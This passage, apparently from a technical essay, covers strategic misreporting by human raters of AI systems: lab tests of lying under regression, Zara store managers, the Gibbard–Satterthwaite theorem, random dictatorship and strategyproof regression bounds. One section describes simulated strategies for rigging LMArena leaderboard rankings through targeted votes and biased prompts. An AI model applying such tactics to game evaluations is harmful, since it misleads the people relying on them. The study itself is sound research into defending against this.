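Their experiments are a better guide to typical damage. They took two real datasets of house prices, treated each house as a person with a stake in its predicted price, and simulated strategic reports. On one dataset, strategic reports from 10% of these people increased the mean squared error by 27%, and reports from all of them doubled it. On the other, the effect was smaller, and when few people were strategic, least squares still did better than least absolute deviations, the strategyproof rule with a power of 1. On synthetic data, adding people reduced the damage, and adding features generally increased it. All the simulated people who lied did so optimally, which real people may not do.

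### A laboratory test

Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012; journal version 2015) tested how real people behave in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, the laboratory study that Huang and colleagues cite. They recruited 96 students at the University of Valencia, put them in groups of eight and had each group play 48 rounds. In each round, a student received an income between 2 and 16, which the whole group could see, and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The students then reported their contributions on a scale from 0 to 24, and a computer fitted a line through the eight reports. Each student earned 5 points minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them, but never less than zero.

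Half the students played under ordinary least squares. The others played under the resistant line, a strategyproof method that splits the data into a left and a right group and draws the line so that each group has as many reports above it as below it. Students in both halves knew their method and saw the same random noise.

| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average misreport | 2.79 | 1.32 |
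| Slope of the fitted line (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Intercept of the fitted line (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average points per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Under least squares, the average misreport was larger than the noise the fitted line was meant to smooth out. Students earned 12% more under the resistant line than under least squares, though least squares should have earned them more if everyone had been honest. The difference in misreporting is statistically significant, but the comparison rests on only six groups per method.

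The students also misreported by 1.32 on average under the resistant line, where lying couldn't help them. Perote and colleagues had expected this, since many people won't realise that honesty is their best option. Misreporting also did the students little harm, because a student whose contribution lies above the resistant line can report any higher value without moving the line. If students were equally prone to pointless misreporting under both methods, the incentive to lie did not cause a little under half of the misreporting under least squares.

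The line fitted by least squares was too flat, predicting about 14.3 for an income of 16 and about 3.1 for an income of 2. Exaggeration on a closed scale would be expected to have this effect. The scale ran from 0 to 24, so a student with an income of 16 could exaggerate by up to 16 points downwards but only 8 upwards, while a student with an income of 2 had 2 points of room downwards and 22 upwards. Exaggeration therefore tends to pull high reports down and low reports up. Misreporting was greatest among students with an income of 16, averaging 4.23. A model trained on exaggerated ratings could be biased in the same way, with scores for very good and very bad outputs pulled towards the middle of the scale.

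The experiment's instructions showed the least-squares group how they could gain by misreporting, using two worked examples. In one, a student with a true contribution of 10 reported 2.3, which raised their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. Few raters are shown examples like these. Even so, misreporting under least squares fell from about 3.5 to between 2.5 and 3 as participants gained practice.

### Zara's store managers

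Zara is the usual real-world example in papers on strategic regression, but the evidence is weaker than those papers suggest. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how the company used to distribute its clothes. Every week, each store manager received a list of the items available to that store, without the warehouse quantities, and requested a number of each size. A warehouse team then adjusted the requests, usually downwards, to match the stock. Managers' rewards depended mainly on their stores' total sales. Caro and Gallien believe that managers therefore often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected that a popular item was running short.

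That is an informed judgement from two researchers who worked with the company, but they don't say how many managers inflated their requests or by how much. Later authors put it more strongly. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* refers to "ample evidence" and Hossain and Shah to substantial evidence that the practice was widespread. Both cite a later article on the project, *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (2010).

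Zara's case also differs from the regression models it is used to illustrate. Caro and Gallien describe the old process, in which people cut the requests by hand. The forecasting model came later, partly in response to the problem, and combined managers' input with past sales. The 2010 article estimates that the new process increased sales by 3 to 4%. This doesn't measure how much the old exaggeration reduced sales, because the new process also calculated shipments for some 1,500 stores in a way that no warehouse team could have managed by hand.

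The Zara case does illustrate that people may inflate their reports even when they agree about the truth. The managers were competing for limited stock, and each knew that the warehouse would probably cut their requests. Raters could be in a similar position if a developer can fix only a few of the faults they report. A rater who expects most complaints to go unanswered has a reason to call every fault severe.

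### Votes that move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards for language models resemble preference training. On a site such as LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. As with a reward model, this amounts to a Borda count, so burying should work here too. Leaderboard positions affect funding and sales, so model developers and their supporters have a strong reason to try it.

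In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far strategic votes could raise a model's rank, using a public dataset of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. They picked a model to promote, generated new comparisons between random pairs of models, and added up to 10,000 votes chosen to help the target, equal to about 10% of the dataset. In the most thorough version, the simulated voter calculated which answer in each pair would most improve the target's score. This raised models by up to 20 places. Of the 55 models, 23 rose by more than ten places, and eight could reach the top five.

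A much cruder strategy did nearly as well. The voter backed the target whenever it appeared and otherwise voted for the weaker of the two models, which lowers the ratings of the target's strongest rivals. Models rose by up to 15 places, and 15 of them could reach the top five. Under either strategy, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, under 2% of the total.

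Fleisig and colleagues ran these simulations on real data and did not try to move any live ranking. The simulated voter always knows which models wrote the responses, although the site hides their names. The number of votes needed to move a ranking also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so if the same proportions held there, moving a model up two or three places could take as many as 100,000 votes. Newer or more specialised leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, have about as many votes as the dataset in the study and would be much easier to manipulate.

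Users can manipulate results without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated users who voted honestly but chose prompts that favoured the target model, for example by writing in a language it handled unusually well. This raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such prompts were enough to move some of them. These users skewed an honest result by choosing the questions, much as the organiser in the gerrymandering study by Liu, Guo and Conitzer did by choosing who judged what. Users have the same power when a developer trains on ratings of real conversations, and a rule that rewards honest voting would not stop them from using it.

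Fleisig and colleagues also cite evidence from real elections. Kiribati, in the Pacific, uses the Borda count for some elections, and research by Benjamin Reilly documents that strategic voting and strategic nomination both happen there and work. Neighbouring Nauru uses a variant in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. People try the same tactics there, but with far less success.

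An example with ten candidates helps explain the difference. Suppose a voter honestly ranks a favourite first and the main rival second. Under the Borda count, this gives the favourite a lead of one point over the rival. If the voter moves the rival to last place, the lead grows to nine points. Under Nauru's rule, the same lie increases the lead only from 0.5 to 0.9 points. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's weights to the leaderboard, the most that anyone could gain by entering extra copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change mainly limits the extreme cases.

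### Paid raters

The evidence on paid crowdworkers concerns lies about eligibility rather than dishonest labels. Hao and Duan cite findings that Mechanical Turk workers lied on screening questions to get into better-paid tasks. Those workers may then have labelled every item honestly, but their lies can still affect the model. If a developer recruits raters from a particular group to represent its views, and some of them only pretended to belong, the data will misrepresent the group even though every preference in it is sincere.

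Hao and Duan also write that recent studies find that workers may misreport their preferences to gain influence or pay. They cite four works for this, at least three of which propose payment rules, including the one by Sun and colleagues. Those papers work out what a self-interested rater would do, rather than observing what raters actually do. Research on deliberate poisoning of preference data also provides little evidence of how often ordinary raters lie.

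None of the studies described here observed paid raters at an AI laboratory giving false labels to steer a model. Such behaviour would be hard to spot even if it were common, because a false label looks just like an honest minority view when no one else knows which response the rater really thinks is better. Perote and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning every student a true value, which let them measure each lie exactly.

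Strategic misreporting may be less common among contractors than among the students in Valencia. The students' earnings depended on the fitted line, they knew exactly how the computer would draw it, and they saw the result after each of the 48 rounds. None of this is likely to be true for a contractor paid per comparison, and the effect of a false label may take months to appear. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers differ from contractors in that they have to use the next version.

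## Why can no rule be both fully honest and best for the group?

A developer who can't tell how many raters misreport might look for a strategyproof aggregation rule, meaning one under which no rater gains by lying. The median is strategyproof when raters set a single number. But when raters may hold any preferences over three or more possible results, the only strategyproof rules are ones that few developers would want.

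### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result, in 1973 and 1975. It applies to voting rules that use everyone's ranking of the options to pick one winner, without using chance. As Gibbard restates it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), every such rule either lets some voter gain by lying in some situation, makes one voter a dictator who always gets their favourite of the options that can win, or allows no more than two options to ever win.

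With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. This is why burying needed a third output. A dictatorship is also strategyproof, because the dictator gets whatever they ask for and nobody else's answer affects the result.

The theorem also requires that voters could hold any ranking. Suppose three raters choose between short, medium and long responses. If nobody ranks medium last, every preference is single-peaked and no rater can gain by lying under the median rule. But suppose one rater likes long best, short second and medium least, while the other two ask for short and medium. If this rater answers honestly, the median is medium, their worst result, so they do better by claiming to want short, which makes the median short.

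The proof is easiest to follow with two raters and three outputs. It uses an idea that Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg applied to this problem in 1990. If the first rater's report is held fixed, the second rater can still bring about certain outputs by changing their own report. These outputs form the second rater's menu. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest report must always get the second rater their favourite output on the menu, because otherwise they would lie to get it.

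Suppose the first rater's favourite is A. Some pair of reports makes A win. If the second rater gives their report from that pair, the first rater can get A, so an honest report must also get them A. A is therefore always on the second rater's menu. Now suppose the menu also contains B but not C. A similar argument shows that the menu depends only on the first rater's favourite, so the rest of that ranking can be anything. Let the first rater rank the outputs A, C, B and the second rank them C, B, A. The second rater can't get C, so they get B, which the first rater likes least. If the first rater had claimed that C was their favourite, C would have been on the menu and the second rater would have got it, which the first rater prefers to B.

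So the menu must hold either A alone or all three outputs. The first rater gets their favourite if it holds only A, and the second rater gets theirs if it holds all three. A similar step shows that which rater gets their way can't depend on what the first rater's favourite is, so one of them always gets their favourite and is a dictator.

Asking raters for a different kind of answer doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for any kind of answer, which would include scores, pairwise choices or feature weights. Unless the rule is trivial, some rater's best answer will sometimes depend on how the others answer.

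### Rules that use chance

Gibbard's 1977 paper considers rules in which the votes set each option's probability of winning, and gives three examples that are strategyproof. A developer could draw one ballot at random and choose that voter's favourite, draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets only one voter affect the result or confines the result to a fixed pair of options. He considered any such mixture "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the theorem from rankings to any finite set of possible reports.

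Drawing two options at random can produce a pair that everybody dislikes. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never choose one when every rater prefers the same alternative, the only fully honest rule is random dictatorship, which picks one rater with fixed probabilities and chooses that rater's favorite option.

Random dictatorship is still poor at finding compromises. Suppose one rater values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while another values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. Picking one of them at random to decide gives each an even chance of 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, so both would rather have C for certain. Gibbard also proved that a strategyproof rule must give one fixed voter all the power if it never chooses a lottery that everyone would swap for another.

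### From an election to a trained model

These theorems rule out certain voting rules but don't measure how much welfare a group loses by requiring honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues use them to quantify that loss for RLHF. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof training method can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare.

The argument starts by treating an election as a training problem, with raters as voters and outputs as candidates. Every output gets its own feature, so a rater's weight on that feature is the rater's reward for that output. A rater's favourite output gets a reward of 1, their second choice gets slightly less than 1, and everything else gets close to 0. Because no two outputs share a feature, raters can hold any ranking, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires.

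Suppose a strategyproof training method always achieved more than $1/k$ of the best welfare. A developer could use it as a voting rule by converting each voter's ranking into rewards, training the model on them and electing its output. This rule would also be strategyproof, because a voter who gained from a false ranking would be a rater who gained from false rewards.

It would also have no dictator. Take four raters and four outputs, with 0.99 as the value of a second choice:

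| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Raters 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 3.99 | 2.98 | 0.03 |

If rater 1 were the dictator, the model would produce A, for a total of 1, when B would give 3.99. A's total is just over a quarter of the best, and this fraction approaches a quarter as the value of a second choice approaches 1. So a method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best total greater than a quarter cannot have a dictator.

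The elections must also have at least three possible winners. If all four raters rank C first and D second, A and B are nearly worthless to everyone, so the method has to choose C or D. If they all rank A and B at the top, it has to choose A or B. The same is true of every other pair, so at most one output can be unable to win. The voting rule would therefore be strategyproof, with no dictator and at least three possible winners. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no such rule exists, so no such training method exists either.

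With $k$ raters, average welfare in the worst case is at least $(k-1)/k$ below the best result, which is about 1. For four raters, that is a drop from about 1 to about 0.25 or lower.

Methods that use chance need a different example. Suppose each of the four raters has a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all four have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared output gives a total of 3.96. Picking a rater at random and producing their favourite gives a total of about 1, again about a quarter of the best. A method that draws two outputs at random and holds a vote would do well if it drew the shared one, but that almost never happens when there are enough outputs.

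This part of the proof is a little loose because it assumes that Gibbard's one-voter rules always choose that voter's favourite. A rule that picks a rater at random and then tosses a coin between their top two outputs is also strategyproof, and in this example it would reach about 63% of the best welfare. But if every rater ranked the shared output third, behind two outputs that no other rater liked, this rule would never choose it and would reach only about a quarter of the best welfare. Similar rules that choose from more of a rater's top outputs fail in the same way if the shared output is ranked lower still.

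### What drawing a rater guarantees

Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. It also meets the $1/k$ limit if nobody's utility can be negative and every rater is equally likely to be drawn.

Let $m_i$ be rater $i$'s ideal model and $m^*$ the model with the highest social welfare. The expected welfare of random dictatorship is

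$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W(m_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{u_i(m_i)}{k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{u_i(m^*)}{k} \;=\; \frac{W(m^*)}{k}.$$

The first inequality holds because it drops the utilities of everyone except the rater whose model is picked, and those utilities can't be negative. The second holds because each rater likes their own ideal model at least as much as $m^*$. If raters have unequal chances of being picked, the guarantee shrinks to the smallest of those chances, so equal chances give the best guarantee.

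If the number of outputs is unlimited, no strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share of the best welfare than random dictatorship. With few outputs and many raters, a developer can get a better guarantee by picking an output at random, without asking the raters. With four outputs, this achieves at least a quarter of the best welfare on average, however many raters there are, whereas random dictatorship among 1,000 raters guarantees only a thousandth.

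Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, studied how such guarantees shrink as the number of options $m$ grows. They found a strategyproof rule that guarantees a share of at least order $m^{-3/4}$, better than the $1/m$ from picking an option at random. With enough voters, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than order $m^{-2/3}$. A language model can produce so many different responses that both bounds are close to zero.

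### When utilities can be negative

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a seemingly harsher conclusion about random dictatorship. They prove that, whatever the odds of drawing each rater, there are preferences for which it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. They measure a rater's welfare relative to a model that decides every question by tossing a coin, so a rater who would have preferred the coin has negative welfare. Random dictatorship does badly when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority leans mildly the other way.

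In the college-application example, the chatbot can either mention the Pell Grant or leave it out. If it mentions the grant, one rater gains 4 compared with a coin toss between the two options, and each of the other three loses 1. If it leaves the grant out, the first rater loses 4 and each of the others gains 1.

| | Mention | Leave out | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater who needs the grant | +4 | −4 | −2 |
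| Each of the other three | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total, counting each rater's worst result as 0 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |

Random dictatorship leaves the grant out three times in four, so its expected total is −0.5. This is worse than tossing a coin, and the best possible total is +1.

The last row of the table describes the same four people on a scale without negative numbers. Adding 4 to the first rater's utilities and 1 to everyone else's raises every total by 7. Random dictatorship then achieves 6.5 out of 8, or 81%, well above the guaranteed quarter. It falls 1.5 short of the best total on both scales, because moving zero changes the ratio between two totals but not the difference. The two theorems describe the same outcomes for the raters and differ only in where they put zero.

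In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the shortfall is at most twice the best welfare. This is because every behaviour has an exact opposite, so no result can be further below the coin toss than the best one is above it. However, the ratio of the best welfare to the achieved welfare has no upper bound.

The scale a developer should use depends on the question. The $1/k$ guarantee does not ensure that random dictatorship would improve on the developer's existing model. To make that comparison, the developer should set the existing model at zero, and some raters may well end up below zero.

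### How much this matters in ordinary cases

One bad example is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, and the examples above are extreme. In the private-favourites example, each rater's favourite is useless to the others, and the shared option is worth almost as much to each rater as their own favourite. If the shared option were worth 0.5 to each rater, random dictatorship would achieve half the best welfare instead of a quarter. In the example where three raters set one number, with ideals of 2, 5 and 8 and a utility of 10 minus the distance, random dictatorship achieves an average utility of 7.33, or 92% of the best possible 8, which the median achieves.

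Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship costs little when raters are alike. If $\theta_i$ is rater $i$'s list of feature weights, $\bar\theta$ the group's average and $\lambda_i$ the chance of drawing rater $i$, then

$$\text{shortfall in average welfare} \;\le\; D\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the model's possible behaviours are. The bound can be very loose. For the grant example it gives 3.75, ten times the true shortfall of 0.375 per rater.

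They then calculated the shortfall for preferences fitted to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four cases, and it lost less where majorities were larger. These losses are averages, and some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have been better off with a coin toss. The same was true under the model with the highest total welfare, so the honesty requirement was not the cause.

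A developer who keeps a rule that isn't strategyproof can't count on successful lies being rare or hard to find. Computer scientists spent years designing voting rules under which finding such a lie is computationally hard in the worst case. But Procaccia, in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, points to evidence that the prominent rules are usually easy to manipulate. The hardest cases are unusual, as are the worst-case welfare examples, so neither is a good guide to what a developer will usually face. Procaccia suggests looking instead for strategyproof rules that use chance and come close to established ones.

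### Giving up a premise

A developer who wants both honesty and high welfare has to give up one of the assumptions behind the theorems.

One option is to limit the preferences that raters can have. This works for the median when preferences are single-peaked, but it can fail when a model has several adjustable qualities. Taking the median of each quality separately keeps raters honest as long as their ideal for one doesn't depend on the others. Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if raters may care even slightly about combinations, such as wanting longer answers only when they are also warmer, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes must have a dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a different limit. They show that when a model faces a series of two-way choices and a rater's welfare adds up across them, voting separately on each choice is strategyproof.

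A developer can also settle for approximate strategyproofness, which lets raters gain only a little by lying, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with a median of raters' reward models. But many small lies can add up to a large effect. Suppose 1,000 raters report numbers between 0 and 1 and the developer takes the mean, so no single report can move it by more than 0.001. If their ideals are spread like those of the five raters on a closed scale, exaggeration still moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.4. Approximate strategyproofness therefore protects the result only if raters don't bother to lie for such small gains.

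If raters can be charged money, we can no longer assume that they care only about which model they get. When a rater has to pay for the influence their report has on the model, the charge can cancel out what they would gain by lying. But the developer needs raters who can be charged, and volunteers who rate a chatbot's answers would probably stop if they had to pay.

The theorems also assume that only the rater knows what they really think. If the developer can later check a report against the facts, it can reduce the rater's pay or influence when the report is false. That works for rain forecasts and for labels such as whether a piece of code runs, but not for a rater's own taste in answers, because there are no facts to check it against.

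## Which rules for fitting ratings and yes/no labels make honesty safe?

The impossibility theorems assume that a rater might rank the possible models in any order. But a rater who gives an item a numerical score often likes a model less the further its score for that item is from their own. For such preferences, there are rules that make honesty safe, and in several cases researchers have worked out exactly how much accuracy those rules lose.

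### Moulin's theorem

Moulin's 1980 paper showed more than that the median is strategyproof. It described every strategyproof rule for setting one number that treats all raters alike. As *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* states the theorem, each such rule takes the $n$ reports, adds $n+1$ fixed numbers called phantoms, and returns the median of the whole list:

$$f(s_1,\dots,s_n) = \text{median}(s_1, \dots, s_n, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n+1}).$$

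The developer chooses the phantoms before seeing any reports, and they can be infinite. With three raters there are four phantoms. Two at $-\infty$ and two at $+\infty$ cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Three at $-\infty$ and one at $+\infty$ give the lowest report. If all four are 5, the result is 5 whatever the raters report. A developer who thinks 3 is a sensible default can use $-\infty$, 3, 3 and $+\infty$. The result then differs from 3 only if all three raters report a higher number or all three report a lower one.

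Under all these rules, if the other reports stay fixed, the result is the median of a rater's own report and two numbers, $\ell$ and $h$, that the rater can't affect. A rater whose ideal lies between $\ell$ and $h$ gets that ideal by reporting it. Any other rater who reports honestly gets whichever of $\ell$ and $h$ is closer to their ideal, which is the best result they could get. When the other two raters reported 2 and 5 under the median rule, $\ell$ was 2 and $h$ was 5.

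### From a number to a fitted model

A search company might pay people to score how well web pages match search terms, then train its ranking on the scores. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) uses the search term "Jaguar" to show how raters might distort their scores. An animal lover who knows that the car maker's site usually comes first may score it unfairly low, and a car enthusiast may respond by scoring it too high.

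Hossain and Shah used the simplest model of this problem, in which each rater scores one item with public features and cares only about the prediction for that item. Least squares isn't strategyproof in this model, but Dekel and colleagues prove that no rater can gain by lying if the developer instead minimises the sum of absolute errors.

To see why, hold the other raters' scores fixed. Let $G(v)$ be the smallest total absolute error the developer can achieve on everyone else's items while predicting $v$ for this rater's item. If the rater reports $s$, the developer picks the $v$ that minimises

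$$G(v) + |v - s|.$$

The second term pulls the prediction towards the report with the same force however far away the report is. The prediction moves towards $s$ until it gets there or until the slope of $G$ reaches 1 on the way up or $-1$ on the way down. If $G$ has slope $-1$ at $\ell$ and slope 1 at $h$, the prediction is the median of $s$, $\ell$ and $h$, as in Moulin's theorem. With squared error, the pull would be $2(s-v)$, which gets stronger as the report moves away, so a rater could shift the prediction further by exaggerating.

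This argument requires $G$ to be convex (its slope never falls as $v$ rises). $G$ is convex if the set of available models is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of any two models gives the predictions of a third model in the set. Linear models have this property.

Hossain and Shah's results showed that minimizing errors raised to a power above 1 isn't strategyproof. Powers below 1 can fail too. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, four raters want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the developer picks the number with the smallest sum of square-rooted distances, which is 2. If the last rater reports 4 instead of 6, the result becomes 4, which is 2 closer to what they want.

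Minimising absolute error also protects against raters who coordinate their lies. If their lies change the fitted model, at least one of them ends up worse off. The developer needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally good fits, such as taking the one with the smallest coefficients. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* shows that the developer can also weight some items more heavily and add a convex penalty on large coefficients, provided that neither the weights nor the penalty depends on the reported scores.

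Other ways to fit a line also make honesty safe, including the resistant line that half the students in Valencia used. Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña proposed a wide family of such rules in 2004, but part of their proof was wrong. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* gives a counterexample with six raters, in which one rater's true score for an item is 3 but one of these rules predicts 1. The rater can raise the prediction to 1.8 by reporting 1.8. The paper adds stricter conditions under which the rules do make honesty safe, and extends the rules from lines to models with any number of features.

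### One rater, many scores

Minimising absolute error is no longer strategyproof when raters score many items, as real raters usually do. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two raters score three items each, and the model has to predict the same number for every item. The first rater's true scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. Predicting 0 and predicting 1 give the same total error, and the developer's tie-breaking rule picks 0, which is wrong for two of the first rater's items. If the first rater instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the model predicts 1, which is wrong for only one of that rater's items.

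The first rater gains by reporting scores that fit their favourite model perfectly, so the developer can make this change for every rater in advance. The developer finds the model that best fits each rater's own scores, replaces those scores with the model's predictions, and then fits one model to all the predictions by minimising absolute error. Dekel and colleagues call this project-and-fit. It is strategyproof if the model is a single number or a single coefficient multiplied by a single feature.

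Project-and-fit produces at most three times the smallest possible total absolute error. When the model is a single number, the rule returns a median of the raters' own medians, so at least a quarter of the original scores lie at or below the result and at least a quarter lie at or above it. Moving to the best possible number would therefore bring the prediction closer to at most three-quarters of the scores and take it further from at least a quarter. The ratio of these shares gives the bound of 3. No strategyproof rule without randomness or payments can guarantee a lower bound, even with two raters.

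Project-and-fit no longer makes honesty safe when the model is a line with both a slope and an intercept. Suppose one rater scores items with features 0 and 4 as 0 and 1, and another scores items with features 1 and 2 as 1 and 0. A line can fit each rater's two scores exactly, so the projection step leaves them unchanged. The line fitted to all four scores predicts a quarter of the feature value, which is off by 0.625 on average for the second rater. If the second rater reports 1 for both items, the fitted line becomes flat at 1, and their average error against their true scores falls to 0.5. Dekel and colleagues give strong evidence that no rule can both fit well and make honesty safe for such models when raters score several items and can't be charged.

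### What honesty costs in squared error

Developers usually judge a regression by its squared error. The accuracy lost by making honesty safe is then measured by the rule's total squared error divided by the total that least squares would achieve on honest scores, so 1 is perfect and larger is worse. Until recently, researchers knew only that minimising absolute error keeps this ratio at or below $n$, the number of raters, and that no strategyproof rule can always keep it below 2.

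In September 2026, Huang and colleagues closed this gap for raters who score one item each. The best possible guarantee for a model with $d$ coefficients, counting the intercept, is $d+1$ for any number of raters.

Their rule minimises absolute error but gives some items more weight. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row $x_i^\top$ for each rater's item. Least squares turns the scores into predictions by multiplying them by the matrix

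$$H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The diagonal entry $h_i$ is the item's leverage. It measures how far the least-squares prediction for the item moves when its own score rises by one. The leverages add up to $d$. The rule chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{h_i}\,\left|s_i - x_i^\top\beta\right|.$$

The rule is still strategyproof because the weights depend only on public features. If the model is a single number, every item has the same leverage and the rule returns the median.

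The weights can make a large difference. Suppose the model multiplies one feature by one coefficient. One rater's item has a feature value of 10 and a score of 10, so that rater wants a coefficient of 1. Eleven other raters each have an item with a feature value of 1 and a score of 0, so they want a coefficient of 0.

| Method | Coefficient | Total squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, honest scores | 0.90 | 9.9 | 1 |
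| Absolute error, equal weights | 0 | 100 | 10.1 |
| Absolute error, leverage weights | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |

In a model like this, least squares takes the mean of the raters' preferred coefficients, weighted by the square of each feature. The leverage rule takes the median with the same weights. Weighting the errors equally takes the median weighted by the feature itself, which gives the first rater a weight of 10 against the others' 11, compared with 100 against 11 under least squares.

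The proof that the ratio never exceeds $d+1$ is short. (Huang and colleagues proposed the weights, and ChatGPT derived the guarantee.) Let $r^*$ be the list of errors that least squares leaves, one for each item, and $\hat r$ the list that the leverage rule leaves. The list $\hat r$ splits into two perpendicular parts. One part, $H\hat r$, is what a better choice of coefficients could remove. The other part is the same for every choice of coefficients and equals $r^*$. By Pythagoras,

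$$\lVert\hat r\rVert^2 = \lVert H\hat r\rVert^2 + \lVert r^*\rVert^2.$$

Now let $W(a) = \sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\,|a_i|$ be the quantity that the rule minimises, for any list of errors $a$. An error of one unit on item $i$ adds at most $\sqrt{h_i}$ to the length of $Ha$, so $\lVert Ha\rVert \le W(a)$. Because the rule minimises $W$, its own errors have a $W$ no larger than the least-squares errors do. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the leverages add up to $d$, gives the last step in

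$$\lVert H\hat r\rVert \;\le\; W(\hat r) \;\le\; W(r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\lVert r^*\rVert.$$

So the removable part adds at most $d\lVert r^*\rVert^2$ to the squared error, and the total is at most $(d+1)\lVert r^*\rVert^2$.

Moulin's theorem shows why the guarantee can't be better than 2 when $d=1$. Suppose two raters set one number, and a strategyproof rule treats them alike and returns their shared report when they agree. The rule must then return the median of their two reports and a fixed value, called a phantom, which may be infinite. If both raters' ideals lie above the phantom, the rule returns the lower one. When the ideals are one unit apart, this gives a total squared error of 1, whereas the mean would give 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove the general limit using an example with $d+1$ raters, and the limit holds even for a lottery over strategyproof rules.

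### Letting chance in

Choosing between rules at random can make honesty safe even if some of the rules wouldn't do so alone, because a lie that helps a rater under one rule may hurt them under another. When raters set one number, the developer can return the mean half the time and a randomly chosen rater's report the other half. Michal Feldman and Yoav Wilf showed in 2013 that this reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.5, the lowest possible if raters want to minimise their expected distance from the result.

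Suppose a rater shifts their report by $\delta$. This moves the mean by $\delta/n$, so the rater gains at most $\delta/n$ in the half of cases where the developer uses the mean. With probability $1/(2n)$, the developer uses this rater's own report, and the rater loses $\delta$. The expected gain is therefore at most $\delta/(2n)$ and the expected loss is exactly $\delta/(2n)$, so lying can't help.

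This lottery's ratio is 1.5 for every set of honest reports, because a randomly drawn report has on average twice the squared error of the mean. The median can do better or worse. Its ratio was 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29, for the five raters with ideals from 0.1 to 1.0, and it would be 1.98 with 51 raters at 0 and 50 at 1.

Huang and colleagues extend the lottery to any number of coefficients. The developer draws $b$ raters, fits their scores exactly, and uses the remaining freedom in the model to minimise squared error on everyone's scores. The odds favour sets of raters whose items differ in their features. The expected squared error is at most $(d+1)/(d-b+1)$ times the optimum, so drawing fewer raters makes the model more accurate. But a rater who isn't drawn can still pull the fit towards their own score, and honesty is safe only if the developer draws at least $d/2$ raters on average.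 Drawing exactly that many on average gives a ratio of

$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil + 1},$$

where $\lceil d/2\rceil$ is $d/2$ rounded up. With nine coefficients, the developer tosses a coin to decide between drawing four raters and drawing five. The two ratios are 10/6 and 10/5, which average about 1.83. Huang and colleagues prove that no honest lottery can guarantee less when raters mind absolute error.

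| Coefficients | Best guarantee without chance | With chance, raters mind absolute error | With chance, raters mind squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.83 | 10 |

The last column assumes that raters mind one large miss more than several small ones. Under this assumption, honesty is no longer a rater's best strategy in the lottery for one number. Suppose two raters have ideals of 0 and 1. If both report honestly, the second rater's expected squared error is 0.375. The second rater can reduce it to 0.333 by reporting 1.33. A small exaggeration helps because the gain from moving the mean is proportional to the exaggeration, while only the exaggeration's square is added to the squared error when the developer draws this rater's own report.

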